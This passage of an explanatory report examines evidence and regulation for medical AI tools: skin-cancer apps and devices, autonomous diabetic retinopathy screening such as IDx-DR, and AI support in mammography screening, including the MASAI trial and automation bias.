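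Shah and Agarwal (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set*, tested three skin-scanning apps and ChatGPT on 102 photographs, 51 of which showed skin cancers. Average sensitivity was 46.6% and average specificity 72.1%, and the apps missed 62.5% of melanomas. One scanner, which cost $9.99 a week, found 17 of the 51 cancers. ChatGPT did best, finding 30, although the version tested was GPT-4o, which is now several generations old. The test was small and used difficult images from people with a wide range of skin tones, so its figures are not directly comparable with Wolf's, but they give little reason to think that downloadable apps have become reliable.

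### Skin-cancer devices for doctors

In January 2024 the FDA granted De Novo authorization to DermaSensor, a handheld device that shines light on a lesion and uses AI to analyse the reflected light. According to the FDA (2024), the device is for doctors without specialist training in skin cancer. After finding a suspicious lesion on a patient aged 40 or over, they may use it to help decide whether to refer the patient to a dermatologist, but not as a standalone diagnosis.

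The main trial covered 1,579 lesions that primary-care doctors had biopsied, of which 224 were malignant. DermaSensor reports that the device had a sensitivity of 95.5%, compared with 83.0% for the doctors. Its specificity was only 20.7%. By those figures, it flagged 214 cancers and about 1,075 benign lesions, so roughly one in six flagged lesions was cancer. Part of its high sensitivity therefore comes from flagging most lesions. Doctors had found every lesion in the trial suspicious enough to biopsy, which makes the benign ones harder to rule out. In a later study of 178 lesions in rural clinics, Dermatology Times reported a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 60.7%.

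The FDA has since relaxed its rules for similar devices used by specialists. The FDA's *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (2026) moved them from class III to class II, so makers can now apply for 510(k) clearance. Most of the agency's outside advisers thought there was too little information to set suitable special controls. The FDA disagreed, but it tightened the controls it had proposed. Makers must show at least 90% sensitivity for lesions that are likely to spread, such as melanoma, or justify a lower figure on clinical grounds. They must also show that doctors assess lesions more accurately with the device than without it.

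The best algorithm in Wolf's test, at 70%, would have been well below that threshold. The order also states that these devices are not for the general public. Commenters had warned that untrained users would get more wrong results, and the FDA agreed that the risks would be different for such users. A trained doctor chooses which lesion to test and can overrule the answer, while somebody at home may photograph the wrong mole and has only the app's rating to rely on.

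### Different claims in Europe and the United States

Google (2021) announced a tool that used a phone's camera to help people identify skin conditions. It had a CE mark as a class I medical device, the lowest European class. Google noted in a footnote that the FDA had not evaluated the tool and that it was not available in the United States. Google said its AI model had passed clinical validation, but according to a press report republished by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, the app itself had not.

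Users answered questions about their skin type and symptoms, and the tool listed possible matches from 288 conditions. Medical Device Network reported that Google said the list was not a diagnosis. The tool was still a medical device in Europe, and it was not available to Americans. Class I status would be hard to defend today under the EU's Rule 11 if people use the list to decide whether to see a doctor.

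Other makers of skin tools have accepted stricter classes in Europe. DermaSensor says its device has a class IIb mark there, for use by health professionals. DERM Zero, from the British company Skin Analytics, checks smartphone photographs without a clinician's review. Medical Design & Development's *Smartphone App Provides Clinical-grade Skin Cancer Check*, based on Skin Analytics' announcement, says that DERM Zero has the stricter class III mark and that patients get it through a healthcare provider.

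| Product | What it tells the user | European class | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's skin tool (2021) | Possible matching conditions | I | Not offered |
| DermaSensor | Whether a lesion needs further care | IIb | Authorized for certain doctors |
| DERM Zero | Whether a lesion is of no concern or needs medical assessment | III | Maker's DERM software is investigational only |

The stricter classes of DERM Zero and DermaSensor fit the EU guidance on reliance. No clinician checks DERM Zero's answer, whereas a professional using DermaSensor still makes the decision. Google's tool had a low class even though members of the public used it with no professional involved. That class depended on treating a list of possible conditions as information. Skin Analytics describes DERM as an investigational device in the United States, so the company cannot sell it there for routine care.

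### Does a disclaimer leave the decision with the user?

Anyone who bought Mole Detective on Lasarow's description would expect it to assess their mole. When Live Science asked him about Wolf's study, he said the app was "bringing the technology of a dermatologist method of assessment into your own home". He also said that its main purpose was to raise awareness of melanoma and that it did not make an actual diagnosis. Makers can argue that a disclaimer like this is enough, but their argument depends on users knowing that the app gives information, not a diagnosis, and deciding for themselves whether to see a doctor.

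The results screen gave the same impression. Swanson, a doctor who blogged about the study, wrote that the three automated apps returned verdicts such as "problematic" or "okay". Users see this verdict on a specific mole just as they are deciding whether to worry about it, whereas the disclaimer is general and they may have read it weeks earlier or not at all. Developers can also remove the disclaimer, as some makers of general chatbots have.

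A disclaimer would do more to leave the decision with the user if it helped them judge the result. A person checking a mole doesn't know the correct diagnosis, and "for educational purposes only" gives no error rate. Laura Ferris, one of Wolf's co-authors, told Live Science that the disclaimers also failed to explain what happens if the app misses a melanoma. A missed melanoma becomes harder to treat. A warning that the app calls three in ten melanomas benign would be far more useful.

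There is less evidence about what people do with the results. *Challenges to smartphone applications for melanoma detection*, a commentary, cites a finding that one in five patients under 50 had used a smartphone to help diagnose a skin problem. That suggests people turn to their phones for a diagnosis, but not that they skip the doctor afterwards. Wolf and colleagues feared that patients put off by the cost of an appointment would use an app instead. The fear is reasonable, because some patients delay seeking help even after an all-clear from a doctor, but their study did not measure whether patients used apps this way.

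The case for the apps is that they may send people to a doctor sooner. Ohlhausen (2015) made a similar argument in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Maureen K. Ohlhausen*, when she voted against the FTC's settlements. She argued that an app does not have to match professional care to be valuable, particularly for people with poor access to health information. The advertisements had presented the apps as an aid to checking one's own skin between visits to a dermatologist, and the commission had no evidence that consumers understood them differently. She accepted that the makers had no proof that their apps worked better than an unaided self-check, and would have supported a narrower complaint on that point. The majority thought it reasonable to read the advertisements as promising a dermatologist's accuracy.

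Ohlhausen is right that a mediocre app can do some good. Suppose 1,000 people each photograph a melanoma with an app with 70% sensitivity, and that half would have seen a doctor soon anyway. Suppose also that half of those whose result contradicts their plans change those plans.

- Of the 500 who would have gone, the app clears 150, and 75 of those stay at home.
- Of the 500 who would not have gone, the app flags 350, and 175 of those make an appointment.

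On balance, 100 more people with melanoma see a doctor soon. But if 80% would have gone anyway, the app keeps 120 people away and sends 70, so 50 fewer go. If warnings and all-clears are equally persuasive, the app helps more people with melanoma than it harms only when its sensitivity is higher than the share who would have gone without it. The apps in Shah and Agarwal's test found 37.5% of melanomas, so fewer than 37.5% of people with melanoma would have to be going without the app for it to help more of them than it harms.

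That share could be high, because people who pay for a melanoma app are probably already worried about a mole, or low, if they bought the app because they could not afford a doctor. The calculation also leaves out false alarms. The accuracy studies do not resolve this uncertainty, because they tested the apps on lesions and did not study how people decide whether to make an appointment.

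## Diabetic eye screening with no doctor reading the image

In April 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, software that checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes. It was the first autonomous AI diagnostic system the agency had authorized, meaning that a clinic can act on the result without a doctor reading the image. The mole apps also assessed photographs that no doctor had seen, but IDx-DR's maker had to test it on patients first, and the FDA limited it to one question about one group of people. The company, now called Digital Diagnostics, sells it as *LumineticsCore*.

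### The disease and the photograph

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The damaged vessels bulge and leak. In advanced disease, fragile new vessels grow and can bleed into the eye. Fluid can also make the centre of the retina swell, a complication called macular oedema.

Treatment for retinopathy works best early, when the disease usually causes no symptoms, so doctors recommend regular eye examinations. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule, according to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). More than 24,000 people in the United States lose some or all of their sight to the disease each year.

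A retinal camera photographs the back of the eye through the pupil. Bulging vessels appear as tiny red dots, bleeding as larger red blots, and leaked fat as yellow deposits. Swelling is harder to see in a flat photograph, but specialists can measure it with optical coherence tomography (OCT), a scan that shows the retina in cross-section.

### How IDx-DR reaches a result

In the trial that led to its authorization, IDx-DR worked as follows:

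1. A member of the clinic's staff photographed each eye twice, once centred on the optic nerve and once on the point of sharpest vision.
2. One algorithm checked the four photographs for focus, colour, exposure and field of view. If they failed, the operator could make up to three attempts.
3. If they still failed, staff widened the patient's pupils with eye drops and made up to three more attempts.
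4. Once the photographs passed, separate detectors searched them for bulging vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. A further algorithm combined the findings into one result for the patient.

The software gives one of two results, "more than mild" retinopathy detected or not detected. More than mild means level 35 or above on a standard severity scale, or macular oedema, in at least one eye. American guidelines advise a yearly check for people below that threshold and a specialist's assessment for people at or above it. A family doctor can therefore use the result to decide whether to refer the patient.

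If the photographs never pass the quality check, the software gives no diagnosis. The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, treats a missing result as a possible sign of disease, because bleeding or a cataract can spoil a photograph. The clinic must retest the patient immediately or refer them. In the trial, 10 of the 33 people whose photographs failed had more than mild retinopathy.

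### The trial behind the authorization

Between January and July 2017, Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 adults with diabetes at 10 primary-care practices in the United States. None had a previous diagnosis of retinopathy or symptoms such as persistent blurred vision. The camera operators had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. Partway through, the researchers began recruiting patients with high blood sugar so that the trial would include enough people with retinopathy.

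A certified photographer then took a second set of images of each participant's eyes. These covered more than twice as much of the retina, in stereo, and included an OCT scan. Three expert readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs without knowing the software's result, and their majority view became the reference standard. The study therefore compared IDx-DR's results with those of experts who had better images.

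| Measure | Target set in advance | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |
| Patients with gradable images | 80% | 96.1% | 94.6% to 97.3% |

Sensitivity and specificity are based on the 819 participants who had both a software result and a reference grade. The software detected 173 of the 198 people with more than mild retinopathy and wrongly flagged 65 of the other 621. The specificity in the table is slightly higher than these counts imply because it corrects for the extra high-risk recruits. The software detected everyone at level 43 or above, including all 16 people with new vessel growth, so most of the 25 it missed had milder disease. Nearly a quarter of participants needed eye drops before the software could give a result.

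To succeed statistically, the trial had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%, and it did. It does not prove that the true sensitivity is above 85%, because the confidence interval extends down to 81.8%. If the software had been wrong about all 40 people who lacked a reference grade, sensitivity would still have been 80.7%.

### Why the targets came first

IDx paid for the trial and needed it to succeed. A company that sees the data before the target and cut-off are fixed can choose a target its product has met or adjust the cut-off until the figures look good. IDx discussed the targets and statistical tests with the FDA beforehand, and an outside contractor locked the software and kept the results from the company until the trial was over.

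The trial also had to meet its targets for both sensitivity and specificity, because software that flags every patient has perfect sensitivity but can't distinguish those who have the disease from those who don't. DermaSensor, which flagged most of the benign lesions in its main trial, would have fallen far short of IDx-DR's specificity target.

IDx-DR's targets for sensitivity and specificity involve some judgement. They are close to the standard for human graders in England's diabetic eye screening programme. *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, by Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, gives that standard as a sensitivity above 85% and a specificity above 80%. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Real-Life Advantages of the MONA.health Artificial Intelligence Software*, a 2026 evaluation of a Belgian product, adopted IDx-DR's two targets. But the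 maker of AEYE-DS, a later American rival, used goals of 82% sensitivity and 87% specificity, which allow more missed cases but fewer false alarms.

The IDx-DR trial had to be more demanding because no doctor reads the image. When a radiologist also reads the film, a maker can test whether the radiologist does better with the software than without it. With IDx-DR, every error the software makes is an error in the patient's care, and no expert is in the room to notice a blurred image. The trial therefore had to cover the whole process, from a novice taking the photograph to the final result. The FDA made similar evidence a condition for later products of this type, along with a training programme for operators, a test of whether the training works, and a protocol for deciding which software changes could affect safety.

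### Missed cases in one clinic

Suppose a practice has 1,000 patients with diabetes and no known retinopathy, and it screens the 500 who have not had an eye examination this year. About 100 of those 500 have more than mild retinopathy, roughly the rate among trial participants recruited without selecting for high blood sugar. For simplicity, every photograph is gradable.

| | Ill and referred | Ill and not referred | Referred unnecessarily |
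|---|---|---|---|
| No screening | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Software that just meets the targets | 85 | 15 | 70 |
| Software as accurate as in the trial | 87 | 13 | 37 |

Software that only just meets its targets misses 15 of the 100 people who would go undetected without screening. The 70 people referred unnecessarily get an eye examination they were due to have anyway.

The 15 may be worse off than people who were never screened, if the result persuades them to skip an examination they would otherwise have had. But by the same calculation as for the mole apps, screening helps more people than it harms, because the 85% target is well above the share who would have been examined anyway (about half).

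The FDA expected later checks to catch many of the missed cases, because retinopathy usually progresses slowly and patients should be tested again. This is only partly convincing, because 23 of 24 people in a repeatability study got the same result on all 10 tests, so the software would probably miss the same eye again until the disease got worse. The FDA also counted on patients seeing an eye doctor every year, although the main argument for the product was that half of them don't.

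### Why accuracy falls in new settings

A model learns what disease looks like from training photographs taken with particular cameras and of particular patients. A cheaper camera may show less of the retina, with lower contrast, and miss damage the model needs to find. The FDA authorized IDx-DR for use with a single camera, the Topcon NW400. To offer a version for a handheld camera, IDx-DR's maker ran a new trial at eight practices in 2023, described in *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, several of whom work for the maker of AEYE-DS, report in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (2026) that sensitivity was 81% and specificity 82%.

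Screening results also depend on the patient and the clinic's workflow. Cataracts cloud the photograph, and in younger people a shiny membrane on the retina can resemble fatty deposits and cause false alarms. A busy clinic may have no time for eye drops or repeat photographs.

An almost identical version of IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory set of images, ten percentage points higher than in the trial. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the lower trial result partly to novice photographers and less selected patients, and partly to a stricter reference standard, since the experts in the laboratory study saw only the images that the software saw. The choice of grading scale can affect measured sensitivity even more. In a Dutch study summarised in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, IDx-DR's sensitivity for the same patients was 91% on one scale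 and 68% on another.

### Google's field study in Thailand

Google developed a similar system and took it to Thailand, where its CE mark allowed clinics to use it while the company waited for FDA approval, Fudzilla reported at the time. The Thai health ministry wanted to screen 60% of people with diabetes each year, but the country had only 200 retinal specialists for about 4.5 million such patients.

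Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics. Before the system was deployed, nurses made a first assessment of each photograph and sent it to an ophthalmologist for review. Beede and colleagues found that the nurses' ability to assess the images varied, so there was a need for the software.

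Much of the trouble came from conditions in the clinics, which a test on stored photographs would not have revealed. Some clinics had no room that staff could darken, so patients' pupils stayed small, and the system rejected the poor photographs that resulted. Slow internet connections delayed results. Patients whose photographs were rejected might have to travel to a distant hospital, sometimes even though a nurse thought the image was readable.

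Testing continued despite these problems. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), a later prospective study in Thailand, reported that the system had a sensitivity of 91.4% for sight-threatening disease, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who reviewed the images. Google has since licensed the model to partners in India and Thailand, according to MobiHealthNews' *Google licenses AI diabetic retinopathy model to partners in India, Thailand*.

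### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies suggest that the better products are accurate when they can read the photograph. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (2025), Brant, Singh and colleagues, including Google staff, checked a random sample of 4,537 patients from more than 600,000 whom Google's system had screened. Sensitivity for severe or worse retinopathy was 97.0% and specificity was 96.4%. The system graded the severe cases it missed as moderate, so none of those patients received an all-clear.

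AEYE-DS needs only one photograph per eye. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues report that in its three trials the software had sensitivities of 92% to 93% and specificities of 89% to 94%, and gave a result for about 99% of patients. Those figures are better than IDx-DR's, but the largest trial included only 57 people with more than mild retinopathy, of whom the software found 53. The confidence interval for sensitivity in that trial, 83% to 97%, overlaps with IDx-DR's.

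Some other products are much less useful. Rudnicka and colleagues invited the makers of 25 systems to take part in a study and tested eight, which did not include IDx-DR or Google's system, on 1.2 million images from a London screening programme. Sensitivity for disease that needed referral ranged from 83.7% to 98.7%. Among people with no visible retinopathy, the systems wrongly flagged between 4.3% and 61.4%. All eight had, or were seeking, the same class of CE mark, so a hospital could not have told them apart by their regulatory status. The researchers also intended the software to have a more limited role than IDx-DR. It would clear low-risk patients, and human graders would read the remaining images.

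Unreadable photographs are a bigger problem in everyday use than the trials suggested. In *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025) tested IDx-DR without eye drops on 1,716 patients at a German diabetes centre. A third got no result, because staff could not take a full set of photographs or the software rejected them. Sensitivity was 90.2% among patients with a result, but 52.7% if everyone without a result counts as undetected.

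The product's safety then depends on what happens to patients without a result. Of the 313 people in the study with more than mild retinopathy, IDx-DR flagged 165, missed 18 and gave no result for 130. If the clinic refers everyone without a result, as the American label requires, 94% of the 313 get a referral, but the clinic has to refer 900 of its 1,716 patients, more than half.

American clinics have had similar trouble. Bonavitacola (2026), in *AAO 2026*, reports that AI cameras in 20 clinics run by Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, produced a result in 72% of just over 4,000 examinations. At that rate, 140 of the 500 patients in the worked example would get no result. Counting these patients and those with positive results, software that just meets its targets would send about half of the 500 to a specialist.

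A referral helps only if the patient goes. LSHTM's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026) describes a randomized trial of 2,378 people at 24 hospitals in Tanzania. Among those with retinopathy that needed referral, 35.9% of the AI group saw a specialist within eight weeks, compared with 18.2% of the standard screening group. The AI group received results and counselling on the spot. According to the trial's protocol, *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania*, the standard group typically waited two to four weeks for a phone call. The benefit may come more from speed than from accuracy. Even in the AI group, nearly two-thirds of those who needed referral did not see a specialist within eight weeks. At that rate, only about 31 of the 85 people referred in the worked example would see one.

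### Did strict requirements delay useful screening?

A trial that takes a year delays screening, and some people lose sight because their treatable disease goes undetected. In the worked example, 85 people miss a referral because of a year's delay. IDx did not take long to meet the requirements for IDx-DR, however. It enrolled its first patients in January 2017, applied to the FDA in January 2018 and received authorization three months later.

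Several years after the FDA allowed IDx-DR and a second system, EyeArt, onto the market, the two accounted for less than 0.1% of diabetic eye screening in the United States, according to Dvey-Aharon and colleagues. They blame the products' design, particularly the need for several good photographs and often eye drops, which they say can take up to 30 minutes. They are describing competitors' products, but the German and Boston results support their complaint about photographs.

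This objection is stronger than the one about delay, because a strict quality check also turns patients away. Poschkamp and colleagues tested an alternative, RetCAD, which scores even poor photographs. At the manufacturer's setting, RetCAD missed 80 people with more than mild retinopathy, while IDx-DR missed 18. When the researchers lowered the cut-off, RetCAD missed as few severe cases as IDx-DR while referring 766 patients instead of 900. But they chose the new cut-off and measured its accuracy on the same patients, which fixing targets in advance is meant to prevent, so the result needs to be confirmed in another group.

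The argument for the FDA's approach is that IDx-DR could reasonably be used without a doctor reading the image because its claim is narrow and its fallback is safe. It looks for one disease, in adults who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. Its label states that it does not check for glaucoma or any other disease. Because no doctor is there to catch errors, the harm from an error has to be small, and here it mostly is. A false alarm leads to a routine eye examination, a missed case usually worsens slowly, and a patient whose photograph is unreadable is sent to someone who can examine the eye.

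Few other uses of imaging AI meet those conditions. A "normal" result on a chest X-ray has to rule out dozens of diseases, some of which can become incurable within months, and a false alarm can lead to a biopsy.

The fallback also depends on having a specialist to refer patients to. Before installing the cameras, the Boston team confirmed that eye doctors would accept referrals. Where the nearest specialist is a day's journey away, a patient with an unreadable photograph may be no better off than before the test.

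## AI as a second reader in breast-cancer screening

In breast-screening programmes that use AI, a radiologist normally still reads every mammogram (a breast X-ray), and the software replaces a second reader or helps the first. This ought to be safer than autonomous eye screening, because the radiologist can catch the software's mistakes. But American clinics used an earlier kind of software in a similar way for well over a decade, and large studies found little or no benefit.

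### Computer-aided detection

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks specks of calcium and dense areas on a mammogram that might be cancer. The radiologist looks again at each marked area and decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. The FDA approved one such system, ImageChecker, in June 1998, about six months after its maker applied. The agency reviewed it through premarket approval, its most demanding route, rather than 510(k) clearance. Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves ImageChecker Computer System* reported that radiologists in the supporting studies found almost 88% of cancers with the device, compared with about 80% without it.

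In 2001, radiologists used computer-aided detection (CAD) for fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, raised its payment for CAD in 2002. By 2008, radiologists used it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

A later study covered ordinary practice at 43 facilities in three states from 1998 to 2002. Seven of them adopted computer-aided detection (CAD) during that period. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and the biopsy rate rose by a fifth, but the cancer detection rate barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but this could easily be due to chance because there were only 156 cancers among the women screened with CAD.

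A follow-up study, summarised by NEJM Clinician, covered 1.6 million mammograms at 90 centres, 25 of which used CAD. Specificity fell much less, from 91.9% to 91.4%, but sensitivity did not change. The Hospitalist's *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD* describes a third study, of 625,625 digital mammograms, in which CAD did not improve accuracy on any measure or in any group of women. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms with or without it. Among the 107 radiologists who worked both ways, sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without. This subgroup result needs caution, but it could be explained by radiologists looking less carefully at areas the software had not marked. By then Americans were spending more than $400 million a year on CAD.

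None of these studies was randomized, and facilities that bought CAD may have differed from the rest in ways the researchers could not measure. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), a randomized British trial of 31,057 women, was more favourable to CAD. One reader using CAD found almost the same number of cancers as two readers, so CAD may have had some value as a substitute for a second reader. In the United States, most mammograms had only one reader, and CAD was added to that reading.

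### Why approval came before evidence of benefit

ImageChecker was approved to mark areas of a mammogram for a radiologist's attention. Its maker could support that use with tests on selected mammograms and did not have to show that radiologists in ordinary clinics found more cancers with it.

*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* shows how such tests can mislead. Nineteen radiologists read 120 mammograms, 31 of them from women whose cancer was found only after a negative screening. With CAD, the radiologists identified the cancer in 42.1% of readings, up from 32.2%, but they also recalled more of the healthy women (23.9%, up from 16.9%). This trade-off looks more reasonable in the test than it would in real screening, because a quarter of the women in the test had cancer. In real screening, fewer than one woman in 100 has cancer, and the same seven-point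 rise would mean about 700 extra false alarms for every 10,000 women.

Even on an optimistic estimate, for every 1,000 women screened, computer-aided detection (CAD) reveals one cancer that would otherwise be missed and puts 2,000 to 4,000 false marks on the mammograms. Radiologists in a busy clinic cannot recall every woman with a mark, so they learn to dismiss the marks and can easily dismiss the true one as well.

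A trial large enough to measure CAD's effect on sensitivity reliably before the software went on sale was hardly practical. Cancer is rare among women who attend screening, so researchers estimated that such a trial would need about 750,000 mammograms, half of them read with CAD. Meanwhile, Medicare's payments gave clinics a reason to buy the software before its effect was known.

FDA's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020) moved mammography CAD from class III to class II, so new products can now use 510(k) clearance. The evidence a maker must provide can matter more than the route it takes. ImageChecker took the stricter route, but that route tested performance under artificial conditions and so did not prevent the failure of CAD.

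### How the MASAI trial worked

Newer mammography software learns from large collections of images with known outcomes. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, at four sites in south-west Sweden, was the first randomized trial of such software in breast screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to the usual European practice, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. A Swedish cancer charity and public bodies, not the software's maker, funded the trial.

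Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, describe the procedure in the AI group:

1. The software, Transpara, gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Its developers had set the scale so that about a tenth of mammograms would fall at each score.
2. One radiologist read mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.
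3. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists first read the mammogram without the marks and then switched them on, although they could see the risk score throughout.
4. The software flagged roughly the top 1% as extra high risk. Radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

Radiologists always made the final decision and could take difficult cases to a meeting of two colleagues. Before each session, they rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms to read.

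Using one reader instead of two for most women could have caused more missed cancers, so the researchers planned an early safety check. They could have stopped the trial if the AI group's detection rate had fallen to 3 cancers per 1,000 women. Among the first 80,000 women, the rate was 6.1 per 1,000 in the AI group and 5.1 in the comparison group, and the trial continued.

### Results

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, reported detection, false alarms and workload for all the women. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*.

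| Measure | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| False alarms | 772 (1.5%) | 765 (1.4%) |
| Cancers found between screenings | 1.55 per 1,000 | 1.76 per 1,000 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

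The AI group needed 44.2% fewer readings than the control group. If a radiologist reads 50 mammograms an hour, as Lång and colleagues assume, that saves about 970 hours. Unlike CAD, the software did not noticeably increase false alarms.

Of the 76 extra cancers in the AI group, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue. Most of the extra invasive cancers were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. Treating an in situ cancer that would never have caused illness is a harm of screening. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade in situ cancers, which are the most likely to be harmless.

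### Why cancers found between screenings matter

An interval cancer is diagnosed after a negative screening and before the next, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Some interval cancers grow quickly after a mammogram that showed no sign of cancer, while others were visible on the mammogram but missed. In earlier studies, radiologists who reviewed the previous mammogram found highly suspicious signs in about 20% to 30% of cases. Interval cancers generally have a worse outlook than those found at screening.

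Finding cancers that would never have caused harm raises both the detection rate and sensitivity, so either measure can improve without patients benefiting. AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers at screening, but the rates in the table correspond to only about 11 fewer interval cancers (about 82, compared with 93 in the comparison group). Random assignment should have given the two groups similar numbers of cancers, so the other 65 must reflect earlier detection, harmless cancers, or chance. If all 65 were harmless, the AI group's sensitivity for the cancers that matter would be about 77%, not 80.5%. The interval-cancer rate does not have this weakness, because finding harmless cancers does not lower it.

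A software update can also improve an AI model's detection of cancers that screening already finds without improving its detection of those that screening misses. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of a model on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, the share was 44.5%, compared with 45.0% for the older version.

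#### What "non-inferior" means here

MASAI's main outcome was the interval-cancer rate, and the researchers designed the trial to show that AI-supported reading was not much worse than reading by two radiologists. They decided beforehand to accept up to 20% more interval cancers, partly because the software would save work. At the comparison group's rate, that would mean about 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women. Setting this limit involves values as well as statistics, and women invited for screening might choose a different one.

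The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The upper end is below the trial's 20% limit, so the trial met its target, but it would have failed with a 15% limit. The interval also includes no difference, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, rightly calls the reduction non-significant. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026), however, Barcelona breast radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez treated it as a clinically relevant improvement. That may prove correct, since the AI group also had fewer large and aggressive interval cancers, but those comparisons were only descriptive.

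### What MASAI does not show

The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer. Lång told Live Science, in *'A second set of eyes'*, that the interval-cancer rate is a very good substitute for mortality. It is a better substitute than the detection rate, but it may not have changed in the trial, so it cannot show that AI saves lives.

In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every mammogram, including those with the lowest risk scores, so the trial did not test AI on its own. It also tested one reader instead of two, visible risk scores, and marks on the image all at once, so nobody can tell from the results which of them helped.

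Other hospitals may see different results. The trial used one version of one AI product with one make of mammography machine, in a country that recalls unusually few women. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience, and those with two years or less could not read alone in the AI group. The researchers did not record race or ethnicity. They plan to rerun stored mammograms through updated software. This will show how the scores change, but not how radiologists would respond to the new scores.

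### Other large studies

Studies elsewhere have found that AI support does not reduce detection, but their estimates of how much it adds differ. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* gives figures for the national programme in Denmark and for PRAIM, a study of 463,094 women in Germany's programme. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* covers ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial, and AI-STREAM, a South Korean study.

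| Study | Comparison | Change in cancers found |
|---|---|---|
| MASAI, Sweden | Randomized: AI-supported reading or two radiologists | +29% |
| PRAIM, Germany | Not randomized: reading with or without AI | +18% |
| Danish programme | Not randomized: double reading with or without AI | +17% |
| AI-STREAM, South Korea | One radiologist with or without AI | +14% |
| ScreenTrustCAD, Sweden | Same women: AI and one radiologist, or two radiologists | +4% |

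In Denmark, false alarms fell from 2.39% to 1.63% of women screened, while the recall rate in Germany hardly changed. Without random assignment, some of the improvement could come from differences in the women, the radiologists or the equipment.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pools MASAI, AI-STREAM and ScreenTrustCAD and estimates that AI increases the number of cancers detected by 13%, with a confidence interval from 17% fewer to 55% more. The paper advises against using this figure because the three studies tested different uses of AI, such as helping a lone radiologist, as in South Korea, and replacing one of two radiologists.

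ScreenTrustCAD also compared AI alone with two radiologists. AI alone found 2% fewer cancers, which met the trial's standard for non-inferiority. The comparison concerns detection and does not show how many interval cancers would follow if software alone cleared the women, which matters to a health service that is short of radiologists and considering dropping the human reader.

### Automation bias among mammogram readers

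The case for keeping a radiologist depends on radiologists noticing when the software is wrong. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion, and showed them a suggested grade for each that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but the researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

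| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

When the AI's suggestions were correct, the three groups were almost equally accurate, so a hospital that checked only those cases would see no reason to worry about its junior staff. When the suggestions were wrong, even the very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time. Although the experiment was small and a wrong grade does not always mean a missed cancer, the findings suggest caution about applying MASAI's results to clinics with less experienced readers.

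Bias can also come from what the software leaves out. In an earlier experiment with CAD, radiologists were less likely to call a visible growth abnormal if the software had not marked it.

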